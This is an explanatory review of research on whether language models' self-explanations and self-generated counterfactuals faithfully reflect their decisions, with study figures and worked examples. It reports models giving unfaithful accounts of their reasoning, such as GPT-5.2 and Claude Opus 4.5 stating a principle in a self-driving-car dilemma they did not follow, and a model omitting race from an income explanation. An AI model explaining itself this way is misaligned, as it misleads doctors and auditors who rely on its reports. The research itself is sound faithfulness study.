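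### When liking an explanation and learning from it come apart

Choosing explanation methods by their ratings could favour those that make a bad model look sensible. People would probably prefer the disguised loan model's advice to cut debt slightly over the undisguised model's advice to borrow more, even though only the advice to borrow more reveals the fault.

Experiments confirm that people's opinions of explanations can differ from how much the explanations help them. All 60 people in the Space Invaders experiment said the explanations were useful, including the 30 who saw real screens, whose correct answers fell from 19 to 14. In *GANterfactual-RL*, people were dissatisfied with counterfactuals that had helped them understand the agents' strategies. The researchers suggest that interpreting the images took too much mental effort. Hase and Bansal likewise found that people's ratings of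 explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them.

People's ratings of an explanation and their performance with it can also improve together. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, people who saw counterfactual states were better at identifying the causes of failure and reported more satisfaction and trust. But the ratings alone would not have distinguished this result from the one in Space Invaders, where the real screens failed.

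Asking for more kinds of rating doesn't solve the problem. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) uses a dataset in which 206 people rated 30 counterfactuals on eight scales, including feasibility, completeness and trust. According to Liedeker and colleagues, the study found that such ratings predict overall satisfaction. This helps explain why people like a counterfactual, but it only relates one opinion to another. The dataset's creators also altered some of the counterfactuals to cover a wider range of quality. People can rate these as readily as real ones, even though they may no longer be true of any model.

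## Language models that explain themselves with counterfactuals

A language model can write a counterfactual for its own decision, called a self-generated counterfactual. Suppose it predicts that a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 has a high risk of heart disease. If a doctor asks what would have led to a different prediction, the model might reply, "With a blood pressure of 110, I would have predicted a low risk." This explanation is in plain language and requires no search software, but it may be false because the model can answer the doctor without assessing the altered patient as a new case.

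### Testing the model on its own edits

Researchers test a self-generated counterfactual in three steps:

1. Give the model an input and record its decision.
2. In the same conversation, ask it to revise the input so that its decision would be different.
3. Open a new conversation, give the model only the revised input, and see whether it makes the intended decision.

Testing the revised input in a new conversation matters because the earlier exchange shows the model which decision the revision was supposed to produce. In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) measured the effect of leaving that exchange visible. When Llama 3.3 70B revised census records to change its own income predictions, 67% of its revisions produced the intended prediction in a new conversation, compared with 99% when the earlier exchange was visible. For hypothetical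 decisions, such as whether to grant someone a loan, leaving the exchange visible instead lowered the figure from 90% to 77%.

Dehghanighobadi and colleagues tested seven open models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3, Mistral and DeepSeek-R1 families. The models did worst on school maths problems, where most of them produced valid counterfactuals less than 10% of the time. In one problem, a box holds 2 pounds of jelly beans, adding brownies triples the weight, another 2 pounds of jelly beans go in, and adding gummy worms doubles the total to 16. The researchers asked a Llama model to revise the problem so that its answer would be 25. The model changed the first 2 pounds to 3, which makes the correct answer 22. When given the revised problem in a new conversation, it answered 26.

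Outside mathematics, validity alone can be too easy a test of a counterfactual, because a drastic enough edit would change any sensible classifier's decision. To tell whether a counterfactual is also minimal, researchers have to know the smallest edit that would change the decision.

### Mapping a language model's whole boundary

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, solved this problem by using inputs with so few features that they could ask about every combination. They built three datasets of this kind:

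| Prediction | Features (number of values) | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Is this person's income above $50,000? | Age (80), education (24) | 1,920 |
| Is this house worth more than $1.5 million? | Area (20), bedrooms (5), bathrooms (4), floors (4) | 1,600 |
| Does this patient have heart disease? | Age (11), sex (2), blood pressure (8), cholesterol (11) | 1,936 |

Once a model has classified every combination, the researchers know its entire decision boundary, so they can look up whether any counterfactual is valid and find the nearest valid one without a search. The model's accuracy on incomes or house prices doesn't matter, because the researchers compare its counterfactuals only with its own decisions.

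Researchers measured how far each counterfactual was from the original input with Gower's distance, which divides the change in each feature by that feature's range and averages the results. In one case, a model valued a house with 8,000 square feet, one bedroom, four bathrooms and three floors at more than $1.5 million. The model's counterfactual was a house with 2,000 square feet, one bedroom, two bathrooms and two floors. Areas range from 500 to 10,000 square feet, so the area changed by 6,000 ÷ 9,500 = 0.63 of its range. The bathrooms changed by 0.67 of their range, the floors by 0.33 and the bedrooms by 0, so the distance is 1.63 ÷ 4 = 0.41.

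The excess distance is the unnecessary part of this distance. If the nearest house the model priced below $1.5 million were 0.10 away, the excess would be 0.31. An excess of 1 would mean overshooting by the full width of the dataset.

Mayne and colleagues tested Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two versions of DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. In one prompt, they asked each model for a counterfactual, a revised input that would change the model's answer. In another, they asked for the smallest such change and explained how to calculate Gower's distance. The table shows averages for the seven models.

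| Data | Validity, any change | Excess distance, any change | Validity, smallest change | Excess distance, smallest change | Exactly the nearest, smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97% | 0.13 | 36% | 0.02 | 18% |
| House prices | 96% | 0.36 | 20% | 0.03 | 12% |
| Heart disease | 98% | 0.36 | 27% | 0.02 | 14% |

When the models could make any change, they nearly always crossed the decision boundary but went much too far. All of o3's counterfactuals were valid, with average excess distances of 0.16 for income, 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease. When o3 had to raise a house's price above $1.5 million, 46% of the time it chose the largest house in the dataset, which had 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. Such a house would be expensive, but that doesn't show which features affect the model's predictions or by how much.

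When the researchers asked for the smallest change, most of the models' edits were too small to cross the decision boundary. Even o3's edits were valid only 50%, 40% and 32% of the time on the three datasets. No model found the nearest counterfactual in more than 32% of cases on any dataset.

The low excess distances for these small edits are misleading because they were calculated only for valid counterfactuals, and a tiny edit is valid only if the original input was already close to the boundary. Mayne and colleagues didn't measure how far the invalid edits fell short of the boundary.

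When a language model explains a prediction by editing the input, an edit too small to change the prediction is more dangerous than one that is larger than necessary. The larger edit does change the prediction, so the explanation is still true. But if the explanation says that a blood pressure of 130 would have changed the prediction when it wouldn't have, a doctor who relies on it learns something false about the model.

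### Why the small edits fail

One possible explanation is that a language model has no stable boundary to find. Its answers can vary between runs and with the wording of the question. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) raises this as a general objection to judging self-explanations by altering a model's input, since even removing a comma can change an answer.

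Mayne and colleagues tested whether an unstable decision boundary could explain the failures. They wrote 50 versions of the income question and gave them to Llama 3.3 70B, using a setting that makes its answers more random. The boundary hardly moved, and only cases in a narrow band around it received inconsistent answers. Of the small edits that had originally failed, 91.4% failed under all 50 versions. An unstable boundary therefore can't explain most of this model's failures on the income data. The researchers didn't repeat the test for the other six models or the other two datasets.

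Difficulty calculating distances doesn't fully explain the failures either. In a separate test, each model had to pick which of four houses was closest to a given house, so guessing would score 25%. The two DeepSeek models scored about 99% and o3 scored 100%, yet their small edits usually failed too. The other four models scored between 58% and 72%, so weak arithmetic may explain some of their failures.

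Changing the request made little difference to Llama 3.3 70B's counterfactuals. Mayne and colleagues tried 20 wordings of each request and three other distance measures, and none produced counterfactuals that were both valid and minimal.

DeepSeek-R1 70B writes out its reasoning before it answers. In 30 randomly chosen examples about house prices, this reasoning never explicitly addressed how the model itself would judge the revised house. It relied instead on general statements, such as that more bathrooms usually mean a higher price.

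The researchers then told the model to propose a revision, predict its own answer in a new conversation, adjust the revision accordingly and repeat this for at least five candidates. The model followed the instructions, but validity rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and its predictions of its own answers were often wrong. In one example, it predicted that removing 500 square feet from a five-bedroom house of 10,000 square feet would probably bring its valuation below $1.5 million.

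Mayne and colleagues suggest that this failure is unsurprising, because standard training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in another conversation. They leave open whether different training would help. Even the newest models tested, o3 and GPT-4.1, date from April 2025, and OpenAI had replaced them with later generations by October 2026.

### Model size and evidence that people recognise

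Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, found that larger models were much better at editing a text to change their own decision about it. They tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, both of which date from 2024, with between about 1 billion and just over 70 billion weights. Each model classified film reviews as positive or negative and judged whether one sentence followed from another, then tried to change its own answer by editing the text as little as possible. The share of edits that worked rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

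Dehghanighobadi and colleagues' evidence on model size is less clear. They report that smaller models tended to produce valid counterfactuals more often. But in their results for income predictions and hypothetical decisions, the larger model of each pair did better in four of six comparisons. In Mayne and colleagues' study, more capable models had no clear advantage.

The difference may be due to the tasks. A model needs little ability to predict its own behaviour to replace "superb" with "dreadful" in a film review, but there is no equivalent word to swap in the description of a house that it values at just over $1.5 million. Kalyvas and colleagues also measured how close each edit was to the original text rather than to the smallest edit that would have worked. An edit can leave most of a review unchanged and still go far past the decision boundary.

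Kalyvas and colleagues also compared the edits with passages that people had marked as evidence for the correct label. If a model changes ten words and eight of them are in marked passages, its score is 0.8. Larger models scored higher, with a correlation of 0.78 between size and score. They conclude that larger models are better at locating the evidence behind their own decisions, but the scores could also be higher because larger models are better at recognising what people consider evidence.

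In one study, researchers asked a model to list the key reasons for its decision and then edit only those parts of the text. The edits were smaller and matched the human evidence better, but they changed the model's decision less often. Someone who judged the explanations by how sensible they looked would have chosen the prompt that made them less accurate.

### Explanations that help predict a model's answers

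A model can also explain a decision by stating its reasons in ordinary words, and these explanations have done better in tests. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested such explanations from 18 models in the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The newest of these models date from late 2025, after o3, but were no longer the latest by October 2026.

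The study is a simulation test like those described earlier for people, but language models make the predictions. It works as follows:

1. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers choose a similar case. For medical, financial and employment questions, this is a real record that differs in at most two features.
3. Another language model, the predictor, sees the original question, the answer and the new case. It predicts how the first model will answer the new case.
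4. The predictor makes the prediction again, this time with the explanation.
5. The first model answers the new case, which shows whether the predictions were right.

The researchers used 7,000 pairs of cases, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Six of the datasets cover heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, employees leaving their jobs, income, and bank marketing. The seventh contains moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. Five predictors judged the pairs.

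A rise in accuracy is harder to achieve when the predictor is already accurate, so the researchers calculate a normalised simulatability gain:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise a predictor's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is (0.79 − 0.70) ÷ (1 − 0.70) = 0.30, so the explanations eliminate a net 30% of its errors. A gain of 1 would mean perfect predictions, and a negative gain would mean the explanations made predictions worse.

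All 18 models had a positive gain on average, from 11% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 37% for Gemma 3 4B. The table shows five of them. The last column gives the share of cases in which all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain | All five predictors wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
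| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |

Greater size helped among the small models, but not consistently among the commercial ones. The short explanations that Qwen 3 models wrote for users were more useful to predictors than the models' full written reasoning, which was about five times as long.

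Explanations helped some predictors more than others. They raised Qwen 3 32B's accuracy from 65.0% to 76.9%, but raised the accuracy of Gemini 3 Flash, a stronger predictor, only from 79.4% to 84.2%. Predictors more capable than these five might gain even less.

Part of the improvement came from correcting the predictors' bias toward predicting that the answer would change. In cases where the answer stayed the same, one predictor, gpt-oss-20b, predicted a change 35% of the time without explanations and 18% of the time with them. An explanation might have this effect just by defending the original answer, whether or not it gave the model's real reasons.

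### How much of the gain is self-knowledge

Mayne and colleagues tested whether the real reasons mattered by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. If any sensible defence of an answer helps equally, the swap should make no difference.

| Family | Gain with the model's own explanation | Gain with another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
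| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, a model's own explanations did better than other models' explanations, by a statistically significant margin. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have privileged access to their own decision-making. But in the table, other models' explanations produced about nine-tenths as much gain. This may be because models that give the same answer often use similar criteria, or because any competent explanation prompts the predictor to consider what usually matters in heart disease.

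The small remaining advantage has more than one possible cause. Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that it comes from introspection, because they argue that a language model has no access to the internal process that produced its prediction. Many of the tested models write out their reasoning before they answer, and they could draw on that text when explaining themselves. This can't fully explain the advantage, because the Gemma 3 models don't reason in this way and still had an advantage of 1.7 percentage points. The order of the output may also have contributed, since the researchers randomly varied whether a model gave its answer or its explanation first. An explanation that came first may have influenced the answer, which would make it a better guide to that model's behaviour without any introspection.

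### Explanations that mislead every predictor

All five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation in 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading. The label is a little too strong, because it applies even if the predictors would have been wrong without the explanation, and some of these cases may have been hard to predict.

One case from the moral dilemmas clearly fits the label. A self-driving car's brakes fail, and it will kill four men if it continues straight ahead or four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal, so it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. The researchers then swapped the genders, so that continuing would kill the women. By its stated principle, GPT-5.2 should have continued again, but it chose to swerve. It spared the women both times,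 which a reader would not have expected from its explanation.

Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same on this question. Each model answered each version only once, so a single reversal could be random variation, but that is less likely when two models reverse in the same direction. The counterfactual also adds to the explanation in words, because the stated principle sounds reasonable and the only way to discover that the model doesn't follow it is to change the genders and ask again.

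Explanations helped least on the moral dilemmas, with an average gain of 6%, compared with 43% for diabetes. For Gemma 3 12B, the gain on the dilemmas was −30%, so predictors would have done better to ignore its explanations. On a separate set of questions about social stereotypes, the gain was 9% for Qwen 3 32B and 3% for Gemma 3 27B. Explanations would therefore help an auditor least on the questions where prejudice is most likely to appear.

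Yet the models didn't seem to be systematically hiding their use of race or sex. In the income data, explanations were more likely to mislead when the new case differed in education or occupation, which are relevant to income, but not when it differed in race, sex or age. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly have trouble describing how they use relevant features. There were exceptions. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained an income prediction without mentioning race or marital status, but changing them changed the prediction.

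Random variation in the models' answers explains only some of these failures. The researchers asked Qwen 3 32B the same questions repeatedly and estimated that a perfect predictor of its most common answers would have a gain of 78%, compared with the actual gain of 36%.

### Stating criteria is easier than locating a boundary

Harry Mayne led both the 2025 study that found self-explanations unreliable and the 2026 study that defends them. The results are compatible because the two studies used different tasks.

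Suppose a language model replaces the first loan model. It refuses the applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 15, and explains that the debt is too high for the income. From this, an observer can predict that the same person would get the loan with a debt of 5. To write a minimal counterfactual, the model would have to state that its decision changes at a debt of just under 10. A human loan officer might also struggle to give that number, even if the reason came easily.

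The 2026 study rarely required such precision. It sorted numerical features into broad ranges, such as patient ages from 40 to 50, and took its new cases from real data without selecting for closeness to the boundary. A minimal counterfactual is always close to the boundary, where a model's decisions are hardest to predict.

The studies also measured success differently. One tested whether explanations improved predictions on average, which they can do even if many of them are wrong. Predictors who were given explanations still misjudged about one case in five. The other tested whether each counterfactual was true. None of the seven models in the 2025 study was among the 18 tested in 2026, so newer models may also be better at locating their own decision boundaries.

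The 2026 results may not carry over to people, because all the predictors were language models. People may be less careful with an explanation they find convincing. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite two studies in which people often found models' explanations persuasive even when the model's answer was wrong. A doctor convinced by principled reasoning like GPT-5.2's might see no need to test it.

Users can check a counterfactual before relying on it by simply giving the model the revised input in a new conversation. Software could also automate this check and return failed counterfactuals to the model for another attempt, much as outside searches for text counterfactuals do.

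### Training models to report what influenced them

If models explain themselves badly because training never rewards good explanations, adding such a reward might help. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) tried this with two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B.

One method inserts a word or phrase into a question and checks whether the model's answer changes. For example, when asked why Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report, the model might answer that Jordan wanted to be helpful. With the word "secretly" inserted, it might answer that Jordan wanted to take the credit. A faithful explanation of the answer to the edited question should mention "secretly" if the word changed the answer and leave it out if it didn't. The model receives a reward of 1 if its explanation meets this standard and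 0 otherwise.

Cheah and colleagues measured the correlation between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. Suppose that 50 insertions change the answer and 50 don't. If the explanations mention 40 of the first 50 and 10 of the other 50, the correlation is 0.6. A model that mentioned every insertion, or none, would get no credit.

Before training, the correlations were close to 0. After training on randomly inserted words, they reached 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen. After training on hints about the user's opinion, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", they reached 0.66 and 0.61.

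The improvement carried over to questions from datasets the models hadn't trained on, where the highest correlation was 0.69, but hardly to a different kind of insertion. Llama trained on random words reached only 0.18 on hints about the user's opinion, training on hints didn't help with random words, and Qwen didn't improve in either direction. Most of what the models learned was therefore specific to one kind of influence, but an auditor usually doesn't know in advance which kind to look for.

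Cheah and colleagues also trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. The models became good at this but still didn't mention the insertion's influence in their explanations. A model can therefore have the information needed for a faithful explanation without including it.

The paper gives the same scores on user hints, 0.664 and 0.607, for the yes-or-no training and for the training with rewards. This is an unlikely coincidence, so the figures need checking. The researchers determined which insertions mattered by testing the original models, and didn't repeat the tests during training. They acknowledge that the trained models' answers may have drifted towards these old results, which would raise the correlation without making the explanations more honest. The trained models also wrote shorter explanations, especially when they mentioned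 no influence, so a reader may learn less about their other reasons.

Ordinary training may improve explanations too. Mayne and colleagues measured the normalised gain at successive stages of training for Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers published intermediate versions. The gain generally rose during the later stages, which train a model to act as an assistant and to solve maths and coding problems. It reached 34% in the final version of the larger reasoning model. The study covers only one family and doesn't show which part of the training was responsible.

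Cheah and colleagues rewarded models for naming a change that someone else had made to the input. To write a counterfactual, a model has to find such a change itself, and they didn't test whether their training made the models better at finding one.
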